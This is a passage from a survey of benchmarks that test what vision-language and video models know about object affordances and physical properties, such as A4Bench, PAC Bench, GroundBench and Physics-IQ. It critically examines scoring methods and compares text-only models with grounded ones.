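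A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a readout from inside a Qwen model identified the closer of two objects in 99.0% of a set of computer-generated pictures with misleading cues, but the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. A model that fails a question about rolling might likewise contain the information it needs to answer. To find out, researchers would have to locate the activations that separate things that roll from things that don't, change them, and see whether the model's answer changes.

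## Tests that show the object or scene in a picture

A photograph shows a model much of what it has to ask for in AFFORDANCE20Q, such as the object's shape and surface. It also shows what the object is, so a model that recognises a knife can recall that knives cut. Unlike in a text test, the model has to find the relevant thing in the picture before it can say what someone could do with it, which adds another way to fail. Models' scores on picture tests from 2025 and 2026 range from 0% to about 95%, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers built and marked the tests.

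### Low scores on A4Bench

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. Of these, 1,282 concern what an object's shape, size or material allows. The other 718 concern uses that may change with time (nobody can walk on concrete until it has cured), with culture (a thumbs-up hails a taxi in some places) or with the individual (a pushchair seats an infant but not an adult). Some of the objects also look like something else, such as a pillow shaped like a fire hydrant.

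One question shows what is evidently a compass but calls it only "this object". Four of the options are uses (finding a direction, measuring time precisely, navigating in the wilderness and drawing accurate circles), and the other describes a small device that works by the Earth's magnetic field. Three of the five seem to be right. A model that recalls uses from the word "compass" may wrongly choose drawing circles, because the word also names a drawing tool. To be marked correct, a model must choose every right option and no wrong one, without being told how many are right.

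The table shows the published scores. The last column leaves out the questions about misleading appearances, and the published percentages imply that there are 187 of them. Random guessing gets 44.9% on these questions, presumably because most of them need only a yes or no.

| | All questions (%) | Without misleading appearances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human score | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| Worst human score | 81.3 | 81.0 |
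| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.1 | 10.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro scored highest of 17 models, but about a third of its correct answers came from those 187 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher when they are excluded. According to the paper's text, Gemini scored 14.62 points below the best person and 3.39 below the worst, but the paper's tables show gaps of 67 and 63 points.

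Exact-match scoring lowers scores because one wrong option makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of five options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get only a third of the questions right (0.8⁵ = 0.33). But this explains little of the gap between Gemini and the best person. When Wang and colleagues scored each option separately, Gemini was wrong on 39.7% of them, random guessing on 48.4%, and the best person on 7.2%. Gemini therefore covers about a fifth of the distance from guessing to the best person, compared with about a sixth under exact match.

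It probably matters more that the instructions didn't say how many options were right. They asked for "the letters in the given options" without stating that several could be. Gemini picked 39% of the right options, fewer than the 58% that random guessing picks, and 68% of its picks were right, so it chose a little over half as many options as it should have. People chose about the right number. They had studied sample questions and the models hadn't, so part of the gap may come from knowing what kind of answer was expected. It can't all come from that, because nearly a third of Gemini's picks were wrong. Asking about each option separately would show how much of the gap comes from the answer format.

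The way the questions were written also widens the gap. Experts and models took turns revising each question until the model failed to answer it. A model that could answer 800 of 1,000 draft questions would score zero once the writers had revised those 800 until it missed them too. Other models that make similar mistakes will also lose points, but people won't, because nobody revised the questions to make people fail. Wang and colleagues don't name the model they used. A4Bench is therefore good evidence that people can answer many questions that the models of early 2025 got wrong, but its scores don't measure how often those models were wrong about ordinary objects.

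The models did worst on the 203 questions about individuals, scoring between 1% and 12%, while people scored 76% to 82%. These questions come closest to Gibson's point that a ledge affords sitting only to someone of the right size. The scoring problems affect these questions too, so the low scores are weak evidence that models disregard the person involved.

### Properties, affordances and constraints in PAC Bench

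A robot putting food on a plate needs to know that plates hold food and to notice if the plate is upside down. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) calls the second kind of fact a constraint, meaning a condition that stops an action from working in a particular scene. It tests constraints separately from affordances and from properties such as weight.

To test properties and affordances, the researchers used pictures of 115 kinds of household object, some from the web and some from a humanoid robot's cameras. Two people labelled each property, and a model had to choose the right label from a short list. One person listed up to three common affordances for each kind of object. For a chair, these were sitting, climbing and putting things on it. To test constraints, the researchers built 40 simulated scenes, each containing an obstacle such as a block that supports another block,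 and rendered each from three angles. They added photographs from the robot.

The affordance scores below count an answer as a success if it includes at least one listed use. The constraint scores are averages recalculated from the published results, because several of the paper's averages don't match its rows. For example, Qwen 3's row averages 24.9%, but the paper reports 3.3%.

| Model | Properties (%) | Affordances (%) | Constraints (%) |
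|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 35.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.4 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.8 | 40.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.4 | 31.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 24.9 |

Across the 14 models with results on all three parts, property and affordance scores have a correlation of about 0.55. Constraint scores don't clearly follow either. Their correlation is −0.13 with property scores and −0.29 with affordance scores, and leaving out Qwen 3 changes the correlation with property scores to 0.29. With so few models, none of these weak correlations differs reliably from zero. Llama 4 Scout was the best model on affordances and among the worst on constraints, as one would expect if recalling what objects are for and noticing what is wrong in a scene are separate skills.

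Faults in the scores make that reading uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0.0% on the colour, weight and density of objects in web pictures, but between 50% and 53% on the same properties in the robot's pictures. Qwen 3 scored 0.0% on every property in the robot's pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.0% on every affordance in them. Guessing among three to five options would give a score of at least 20%, so a score of zero suggests that the marking program couldn't read the answers or that the model refused to answer.

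Parts of the averages also rest on very few items. The affordance score gives equal weight to 14 object categories and three sets of robot pictures, and two of the categories seem to contain only one object each, since every model scored either 0% or 100% on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got both objects right, which accounts for 11.8 of its 24.4 points. In the constraint tests, each percentage from simulation covers ten scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that one object was blocking another in nine of ten scenes viewed from the front, but in only three of the same ten viewed from the robot's position.

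When Gundawar and colleagues required a model to name all three listed uses, nearly every score fell to zero. One person chose those uses, and a model gets no credit for naming other real ones. The result tables include no human score, so it isn't clear how well a person would match the list.

### Newer models, and whether they need the picture

Nobody seems to have published A4Bench or PAC Bench scores for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from smaller tests, such as one in which Siva and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes/no questions about each of eight affordances. The model was right about rolling 94.9% of the time, opening 92.3%, stacking 89.7% and grasping 82.1%, but it was right about whether an object could be moved only 61.5% of the time. Rolling, stacking and grasping are also PROST concepts. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 39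 pictures for each affordance.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because one answer was probably much more common than the other. On rolling, CLIP scored 20.5%, so reversing all its answers would give 79.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored higher than that. On lifting, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8%, below the 79.5% that reversing the answers of BLIP, another older model, would give.

Sattigeri's study of objects with moving parts tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 chose the right motion for 36.8% of the objects when it had to pick the part itself, and for 89.5% when the prompt named the part. It was also the most accurate model at marking where to grasp a tool in a photograph. But on computer-generated images of the objects with moving parts, no model located the part better than always choosing the centre of the picture.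 The motion questions used those same images, which supports Sattigeri's explanation of the wrong answers.

Models could still have scored high after the part was named by recalling that people push buttons. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models different pieces of information along with the picture. It also changed the scoring of the first two conditions below to give credit for any real part of the object matched with the right motion, because an object can have several such parts. A washing machine, for instance, has both a door to pull and buttons to push.

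| Information given with the picture | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 16 | 26 |
| Name of the object | 26 | 26 | 42 |
| Name of the object, location of the part | 26 | 26 | 53 |
| Name of the object, name of the part | 74 | 68 | 68 |

Always answering "pull" would score 53%, and the models beat that only when the prompt named the part. Telling them where the part was didn't help them enough to do so, even though they could repeat the location almost exactly.

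Sattigeri then removed the picture. When the prompt named the part, none of GPT-5's three scores fell and two rose, so GPT-5 needed only the words to succeed. GPT-4o mini did worse in one condition. GPT-5's answers did depend on which part the prompt named. When Sattigeri asked about a different part of the same object, one that moves differently, GPT-5 gave the new part's motion 86% of the time and the original part's motion 7% of the time. It failed every time the motion changed from a push to a vertical lift. These findings fit a model that has learned what people do with drawers, doors and buttons.

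### Comparing descriptions of scenes with people's

Tests with fixed answers suit small objects better than whole rooms, which may have several places to sit and several ways through. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) instead compared free descriptions of 40 photographs, written by 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models for 15 tasks. They had never published the photographs, so no model could have trained on them. Three of the tasks concern affordances: listing what someone might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and describing where one could sit down. The others cover general knowledge, such as naming the scene, as well as sensations, emotions and predictions.

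The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine distance, which is one minus their cosine similarity. They then set a model's distance from people against people's distances from one another:

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L)

Human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD) is (d − L) / (U − L). Here d is the typical distance between the model's descriptions of a photograph and people's, and L is the distance between one person's description and the average of the others'. U is a high estimate (the 95th percentile) of how far people's descriptions of one photograph lie from the averages for other photographs. For example, with invented values of 0.30 for L and 0.80 for U, a model with a d of 0.475 scores 0.175 / 0.50 = 0.35. A score of 0 means that the model differs from people as much as they differ from one another, and a score of 1 means that its descriptions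 are about as far from people's as descriptions of a different photograph would be.

Given the same instructions as people, the models scored about 0.18 on general knowledge and 0.35 on affordances. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, they scored 0.178 higher on affordance tasks than on the other four groups of tasks (standard error 0.047). In the invented example, that is a difference of 0.089 in cosine distance.

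With the plain instructions, tasks about sounds, smells and touch were almost as hard as affordance tasks, scoring 0.163 above general knowledge compared with 0.171. Prompts that the researchers had tuned to produce human-sounding answers lowered the sensory score by 0.27 and the emotional score by 0.23, but hardly changed the affordance score. Prompting therefore left most of the affordance deficit in place. Two of the researchers judged by eye which prompts sounded most human, so a better prompt may exist.

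The evidence that newer models did no better on affordances is weaker. Scores on sensory and emotional tasks improved with release date. The estimated improvement on affordances was about half that on the sensory tasks, but its 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.06, so the results are consistent with either slow improvement or none. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

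### Six explanations for the deficit

In a second experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues checked six possible reasons for the affordance scores.

| Possible reason | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts leave the model less room to answer | Length of prompts for each group of tasks | No reliable difference |
| Models are less sure about affordances | Count of 32 hedging words such as "maybe" | No more hedging than on other tasks |
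| Models give stock answers | Share of scores below 0, meaning answers closer to the human average than most people's | 13.8%, against 14.0% for general knowledge and 37% to 55% for the rest |
| Models see the layout poorly | Detailed written layout in place of the photograph | Average score worsened from 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Models don't put themselves in the scene | Added line telling the model that it stands where the camera is | Small improvement, mostly for sitting |
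| Captions used in training say little about affordances | Words and grammar in two sets of 12 million captions | Few captions address a reader as "you" |

The researchers had 800 more people answer from the text alone, to check that the written layouts contained enough information. These people scored 0.11 and the models 0.22, where lower is better. Rosenberg and colleagues infer that poor vision doesn't explain the models' errors, since the models still fell short when given the layout in words. That is reasonable, though one researcher wrote all the layouts, and people reading them also did worse at giving directions (0.18) than at finding seats (0.04).

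The same experiment suggests that the gap is smaller for recent models. It tested only the newest model from each of six families, on the sitting and walking tasks. With the photographs, these models averaged 0.16, no worse than the full set of 18 models did on general knowledge. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from the older models, or from the third task, listing possible actions, which this experiment left out.

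The researchers compared how often the captions use 40 words that often describe affordances and 40 emotional words that are equally common in general English. Emotional words made up 52% and 56% of the matches in the two caption sets, and 36% in articles from the how-to website WikiHow. The researchers considered this imbalance too small to explain the models' deficit. The captions also mention spatial relations more often than WikiHow does, in phrases such as "path through the forest".

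The large difference was in how often a sentence with one of these words addresses the reader as "you" or "your". WikiHow's rate was 90 and 93 percentage points higher than those of the two caption sets. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that models need such sentences to learn how a scene relates to someone acting in it, and that captions leave them out because of reporting bias. But how-to articles address the reader whatever their subject, even when it is filing a tax return. Many vision-language models also start from a language model trained on large amounts of web text, including instructions. Showing that the difference in wording affects the models' answers would take an experiment that changes the captions.

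### Whether unlike people means wrong

HCD measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, and nobody in the study checked whether the answers were right. The models wrote 56.3 words on average and people wrote 14.4. A person asked where to sit in a church might mention the nearest chair. A model that also lists the steps, the far pews and a ledge may be right about all of them, but its answer may still be further from the human average. People also had a reason to be brief, since they received 25 cents per description.

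Length alone doesn't explain why results were worse for affordances than for other tasks, because the models' answers were about equally long in every group. But length could still matter more for some tasks than for others. Each extra place to sit that a model lists adds a new object to its answer, while a longer description of a cheerful scene may only repeat that it is cheerful.

The measure can also miss serious mistakes. "Walk straight ahead, then turn left at the table" and "Walk straight ahead, then turn right at the table" share nearly all their words, and a sentence encoder may place them close together, although one could send a blind person into a wall. Answers scoring above 1 are more worrying because they resemble descriptions of a different photograph. They made up 6.2% of affordance, 8.6% of sensory and 1.2% of general-knowledge results.

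Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that understanding what a scene allows may require three-dimensional experience that photographs and captions can't supply. Their results are compatible with that conclusion but don't test it, nor do they show that the models' advice was bad. A direct check of the advice would have people judge whether they could sit in each place a model suggests.

### Reports that change with the observer

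If affordances depend on the agent, a good answer should change when the agent does. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, the 2026 paper in which the dining table becomes a barrier, began as an attempt to measure how much. Farzulla had shown a Qwen model 479 photographs under seven prompts, including those of a chef, a child and a wheelchair user, and compared the words in its reports. His measure was Jaccard similarity:

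J = number of words in both reports / number of different words in either report

For example, "table for eating meals" and "table blocks the door" share one of their seven distinct words, so J is 0.14. The average in the original study was 0.095. One minus this number was interpreted there as the extent to which reports depend on context, or about 90%.

His audit, published in September 2026, found that 363 of the 3,213 usable reports contained no objects at all. An empty report shares no words with any other, so the program gave a similarity of zero to all 2,037 comparisons that involved one, 22% of the total. Without them, the average rises to 0.121. The original figure is what remains after mixing in the zeros:

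0.78 × 0.121 ≈ 0.095, allowing for rounding.

The chef prompt produced 307 of the empty reports. It asked for a restricted kind of object, so an empty list may sometimes have been correct for a photograph with nothing to cook with. The empty reports also explain another of his earlier findings, a statistical pattern he had named the "Culinary Manifold" and interpreted as a chef's distinct way of seeing the world. About two-thirds of the chef's entries in that analysis were blank, and the pattern largely disappeared when he excluded them or treated them as missing. He has withdrawn both the pattern and the conversion of similarity scores into percentages of meaning.

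Even 0.121 is a low overlap, but the observer's role may not be the only cause. The seven prompts contained different questions as well as different observers, and two reports can use different words, such as "couch" and "sofa", for the same thing. Farzulla therefore ran a controlled repeat with 48 new photographs and four roles: an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. The task for every role was to name three visible objects and give one use for each. He worded the task in two ways and ran each version twice with different random seeds to measure how much the reports vary when the role stays the same.

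| Average cosine distance between reports that differ in | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording of the task | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed only | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Photograph | 0.861 | 0.859 |

Changing the role altered Qwen's reports about as much as rewording the task did. The difference between the two effects was 0.015, with a 95% interval that just included zero. For LLaVA, changing the role altered the reports less than rewording the task or running it again. Reports on different photographs differed widely, so both models were at least responding to the picture.

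The repeat shows that low overlap between two reports is evidence of sensitivity to the agent only if the researcher also measures how much reports differ when the agent stays the same. It doesn't show that roles never matter. It used two small models, neither of them the original one, and told them to give an ordinary use when the role suggested none, which probably reduced the effect of roles. It also doesn't show whether a wheelchair user could actually use the objects as described.

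### Robots without human bodies

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) compared models' answers with labels from people in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They described six simple robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot is a cylinder 30 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres tall with only one ability, which is to scoop, push, lift, cut, pick or collect. The scooping robot, for example, can handle only objects that weigh under a kilogram and are no wider than 30 centimetres. The models saw frames from real and computer-generated videos of 100 kinds of object and had to list what the robot could do with each. For comparison, the researchers also described a humanoid robot with the same abilities as a person.

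For the humanoid, Claude had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false answers, of 0.53, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.36 for Gemini. Gemini did best for the other six robots, at 0.50. In nearly all cases, the models wrongly attributed few actions to a robot but missed many possible ones. They did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction materials, which fits the idea that they learned from pictures of people handling familiar things.

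The humanoid results show that a model that misses an action may still know what can be done with the object. The labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting, but the models often proposed throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal, which are sensible actions that earned no credit. Models also got no credit for explaining how to pick up Sattigeri's camera. When the description mentioned a mechanism for pushing, the models listed fewer unrelated actions and found more of the objects that the robot could push.

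Results were worse for lifting and cutting, and both descriptions could be read in more than one way. The lifting robot could lift only objects it could get underneath. The researchers labeled just one kind of object, which appeared 11 times, as liftable, but GPT-5 and Claude also counted things lying on the ground. Jones and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning. But the description didn't specify that the object had to be above the robot's body, and a reader who pictured a forklift might have made the same mistake.

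The cutting robot could cut paper, plastic and wood, and the models wrongly counted a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot among the things it could cut. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models don't understand materials. But a golf ball usually has a plastic cover, and many screwdrivers have plastic handles, so some of these answers fit the description literally. They would still be poor advice for a robot, whose blade has to get through the whole object.

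None of the prompts gave the robot a goal. In a small trial on the real videos, adding a very simple description of the task raised the six robots' average scores by 0.03 to 0.1, so the models could supply some of the missed actions when the prompt described the task.

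## What changes when pictures, video or robot experience are added to training

If text leaves out something about objects that experience supplies, a model also trained on pictures, video or a robot's movements should know more than one trained only on the same text. Comparing two models that are otherwise identical can test this, so it bears most directly on Bisk and colleagues' claim that a system can learn only so much from text. A single model's score can't, because a low score may come from a small model or an awkward question.

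*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model and a grounded one don't measurably differ, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters for the questions at hand. It adds that if they do differ, they can't both be equally good models of the human mind, and data from people should eventually show which is better. A null result may also mean that the added pictures showed nothing relevant, since a million photographs of glasses on shelves would teach a model little about what happens when one falls.

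A fair comparison between a text-only model and one also trained on pictures requires that both have the same size, training text and instruction tuning. Captions are extra text, so the text-only model should be trained on them too. The test should use only words. Otherwise the score would mix what the model learned from pictures in training with what it can see in the test picture.

Many comparisons fall short of this. For example, *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's models could sort 2,500 photographs into 86 categories. GPT-4V saw the photographs and got 90.1% right. GPT-4 got 69.8% right from the tags people had attached to the photographs online, plus three worked examples per category. The gap measures the benefit of seeing the picture during the test, not the effect of training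 on pictures. A footnote adds that GPT-4 may also have been trained on images, so nobody outside OpenAI could be sure it was a text-only model.

### Models built on the same text

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between a text-only model and a vision-language model built by adding image input to it and training it further. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, gave four such pairs 1,400 four-option questions in words, without pictures. The questions include which of four fruits has the roughest skin and whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Many of the questions about visual knowledge involve changing a shape, such as folding a rectangle in half or turning the digit 7.

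| Text-only model | Score (%) | Vision-language model built on it | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9 |

Scores rose in all four pairs, by an average of 2.3 points, so images may have helped slightly. Model size helped far more. Among the text-only Qwen2 models trained to follow instructions, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the score by 14.5 points.

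The paired models also differ in more than image training. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, unlike Qwen2-7B, was trained to follow instructions. The gain from images would be 3.2 points instead of 1.6 if the comparison used the instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B, which scored 47.8%.

The best of the 30 models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, while people scored 86.0%. All of these models are now out of date, but their errors are still informative. The text-only Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 86.3% on touch, hearing, taste and smell, close to people's 88.0%, but only 52.8% on the visual questions, against 85.2% for people. The hardest visual questions were about shapes, symbols and the positions of body parts, and Yang and colleagues trace the errors to spatial reasoning. This resembles Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's finding that models struggled to work out which way a turned object faces.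 None of the questions is directly about affordances, though the ones on touch cover hardness, elasticity and weight, which many affordances depend on.

A separate test compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that models use to represent words. A model got a point if its vector for a word such as "small" was closer to the one for "little" than to the one for "big". BERT scored 72.2% and VisualBERT, which adds images to BERT, scored 64.2%. Newer pairs of models trained with and without images barely differed. CLIP scored highest on words for visual qualities, at 75.4%. It learns by matching captions to pictures, and swapping "big" for "small" in a caption makes the caption fit the picture less well. That may be why pictures shaped CLIP's word vectors but not those of models that learn mainly to produce text.

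In an earlier study, from 2021, Yun and colleagues compared VisualBERT and a video model, VideoBERT, with text-only variants of each. Yang and colleagues report that the models trained on images or video did not do significantly better on the tests, which included questions on physical common sense.

Fine-tuning on the questions helped GPT-4o mini much more than images did. After fine-tuning on part of the set, its score on the rest rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, though fine-tuning did little for the Qwen2 models. The gain from text examples suggests that GPT-4o mini already had some of the knowledge, or could learn it from text, and that its problem was not a lack of pictures.

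### Where images did seem to help

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a benefit from images using a different method. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions, following the instructions given to people in two earlier studies. For example, the models rated how much people experience a flower by smelling it and how much through actions of the torso. The models' ratings matched people's best on dimensions such as pleasantness, less well on the senses, and least on bodily actions.

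GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text alone. The researchers reasoned that any improvement caused by images should be largest on the dimensions most closely tied to sight. They measured that tie by how closely people's ratings on each dimension followed their ratings for vision. The strength of that tie explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. For example, GPT-3.5's ratings of how concrete a word is had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.93. For how exciting or calming a word is, the correlation stayed at 0.64, although there was plenty of room to improve.

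This pattern is stronger evidence than a higher average would be, but the models in each pair also differ in size, text and later training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. If it also matches GPT-4 on the dimensions tied to sight, GPT-4's advantage there didn't require images.

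The results for touch and for hand and arm actions matter most for affordances, and they are mixed. GPT-4's ratings were as close to an individual person's as two people's ratings were to each other. Gemini's ratings were much further from people's, even though it was trained on images.

Ratings are also an indirect measure of affordance knowledge, since a model can correctly rate a hammer as experienced mostly through the hands without knowing what a hammer does to a vase. Models and people may also disagree partly because they use the rating scale differently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' agreement with the rest.

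*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses when models with sensory input do better than models without it. The two studies suggest that part of the answer is what the test measures. Pictures can teach a model that "flower" is a more visual word than "justice" without teaching it to work out how a shape looks when rotated, so agreement with ratings can rise while scores on questions barely change. The gains in Yang and colleagues' four pairs fit this explanation, averaging 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on the others. Xu and colleagues' larger effect may also include the effects of other changes between model generations.

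### Teaching a model what to notice in pictures

Models might learn more from pictures if training indicated which physical facts matter. Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tried this with photographs of household objects in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*. Crowd workers judged which of two objects was heavier, more fragile or easier to deform, and labelled other objects by material, contents or whether they could carry liquid. The researchers added 417,000 labels automatically and fine-tuned InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, on the whole set.

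Training on comparisons requires a score for each object. To get one for fragility, they put a yes/no question about the object to the model and divided the probability of "yes" by that of "no":

s(object) = P(yes) / P(no)

P(A is more fragile than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the model gives a water glass 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the glass's score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It gives a key 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.11. The probability that the glass is more fragile is then 4 / 4.11, or 0.97. If the workers also chose the glass, training pushes this probability closer to 1.

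The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning with a text-only language model that received the objects' names and a few worked examples.

| | Commonest answer (%) | Text-only, given the name (%) | InstructBLIP before (%) | InstructBLIP after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | 64.9 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 94.6 |
| Mass | 42.2 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Material | 37.1 | 73.9 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
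| Can carry liquid | 56.3 | 92.2 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 55.6 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 87.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the vision-language model did worse on average than a model given only the objects' names. On carrying liquid, the closest of the eight properties to an affordance, the names-only model beat even the fine-tuned model, though the percentages imply a gap of only three questions in 64. For fragility, names were no better than always giving the most common answer, but pictures helped. The crowd workers' questions were meant to depend on more than an object's category. A fifth of the pairs they compared came from the same category, where a name can't show, for example, which of two mugs would break more easily.

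The fine-tuned model also improved on density, from 54.2% to 70.3%, without any training on it, perhaps because density is closely related to mass and material. But the labels are people's judgements of photographs, not results of physical tests. Like fine-tuning on Text2Afford, this method trains the model on additional human labels, and it shows that a model can learn to connect human judgements to how things look.

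### How a model can learn from video

Unlike a photograph, video can show a glass fall and break, without any words. A model can learn from video the way a language model learns from sentences, by predicting hidden parts. If a clip shows a glass sliding towards the edge of a table, a model that has learned that unsupported things fall can better predict the hidden frames that follow.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) in this way on more than a million hours of internet video. One network turns the visible parts of a clip into lists of numbers, and another uses these to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference:

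error = | predicted numbers for the hidden part − actual numbers for the hidden part |

Predicting a summary instead of the pixels matters for events like a glass breaking. Nobody could predict where each splinter will land, but a summary can record that the glass is in pieces.

Video alone shows what follows what, but not which arm movement produces a given result. The researchers therefore trained a further network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The network takes the current scene and a proposed movement, and predicts the scene that would follow. Given a picture of the goal, the program tries out many sequences of movements in the network, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first movement and plans again. To use invented numbers, if the network predicts that moving left would leave the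 scene 0.9 from the goal and reaching down towards the cup would leave it 0.4 away, the arm reaches down.

Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing objects that the model had not seen, in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. So a model can learn from video and a little robot data how an arm's movements affect objects, and apply this in a new place. The experiment didn't compare the model with a text-only one, and a robot that can move a cup to the position shown in a picture may still be unable to predict whether the cup would break if dropped.

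### Whether video models know what is possible

Psychologists test babies by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. A model that predicts video passes a similar test if its prediction error is larger for an impossible clip than for a matching possible one. Garrido and colleagues (2025) reported that the first V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, an older test of this kind. Models that predicted pixels, and vision-language models that answered in words, scored closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

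*IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test from the same group, uses more complex computer-generated scenes to check whether models understand that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Most models scored around chance, while people were nearly perfect. The earlier success didn't carry over to busier scenes, although newer models may do better. Neither test is about affordances, but an object must be solid to be stacked and must persist to roll behind a sofa and out again.

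Video generators provide a different kind of evidence because we can watch what they predict. Motamed and colleagues (2025) built *Physics-IQ* from 396 videos of real events, including collisions and spills. A generator receives the start of an event and produces the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the real and generated videos, and 100% means that the two differ only as much as two real takes of the same event. The best model tested scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos looked the most realistic, scored near the bottom, so a realistic video is poor evidence that the event in it could happen.

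When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in 2024, it said the model didn't accurately simulate some interactions, such as glass shattering. When it announced Sora 2 in September 2025, it wrote that a missed basketball shot might jump to the hoop in earlier models but would rebound off the backboard in the new one. That is progress on bouncing, but one example chosen by the developer doesn't show how often the model gets it right.

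The most relevant evidence on sliding comes from an experiment with much simpler scenes. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved at a constant speed, collided or flew through the air. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of their training and failed outside it. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, with colour counting most towards similarity and shape least. A generator that worked this way with real objects might make a ball slide like a box because both are red. Such copying is a form of recall, so replacing text with video doesn't by itself make a model infer from the right properties.

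*AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses video to train a model to learn affordances directly. Given a picture with depth information and a task such as opening a drawer, the model marks where to touch and predicts how the object will move. The researchers cut 321,190 recordings of people, robots, simulations and scanned rooms into 1.24 million actions. Software tracked the object in each action instead of the hand, because a hand also moves while it is approaching. After filtering and manual checks, 59,867 examples remained. The model represents the motion as a smooth curve through space, which is roughly straight for a drawer and bends around the hinge for a door.

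The regions the model marked overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 69.3 on a scale of 100, compared with 45.4 for the best earlier system. The model also predicted motion better than earlier systems on three test sets. The marking score doesn't isolate the effect of video, because the model first learned to mark regions from four sets of labelled pictures, and it contains a vision-language model whose knowledge of drawers comes partly from text. To measure the effect of video alone, the researchers would have to train the same system without it.

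### Multiplying what is sensible by what is possible

SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, gets its knowledge of objects and its knowledge of the robot from different places. A language model that has only read text may respond to a spilled drink by proposing to vacuum it up, in a kitchen without a vacuum cleaner. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ichter, Brohan and colleagues gave the robot a fixed list of short skills, such as finding a sponge, and scored each one as

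score(skill) = P(skill | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | skill, current scene).

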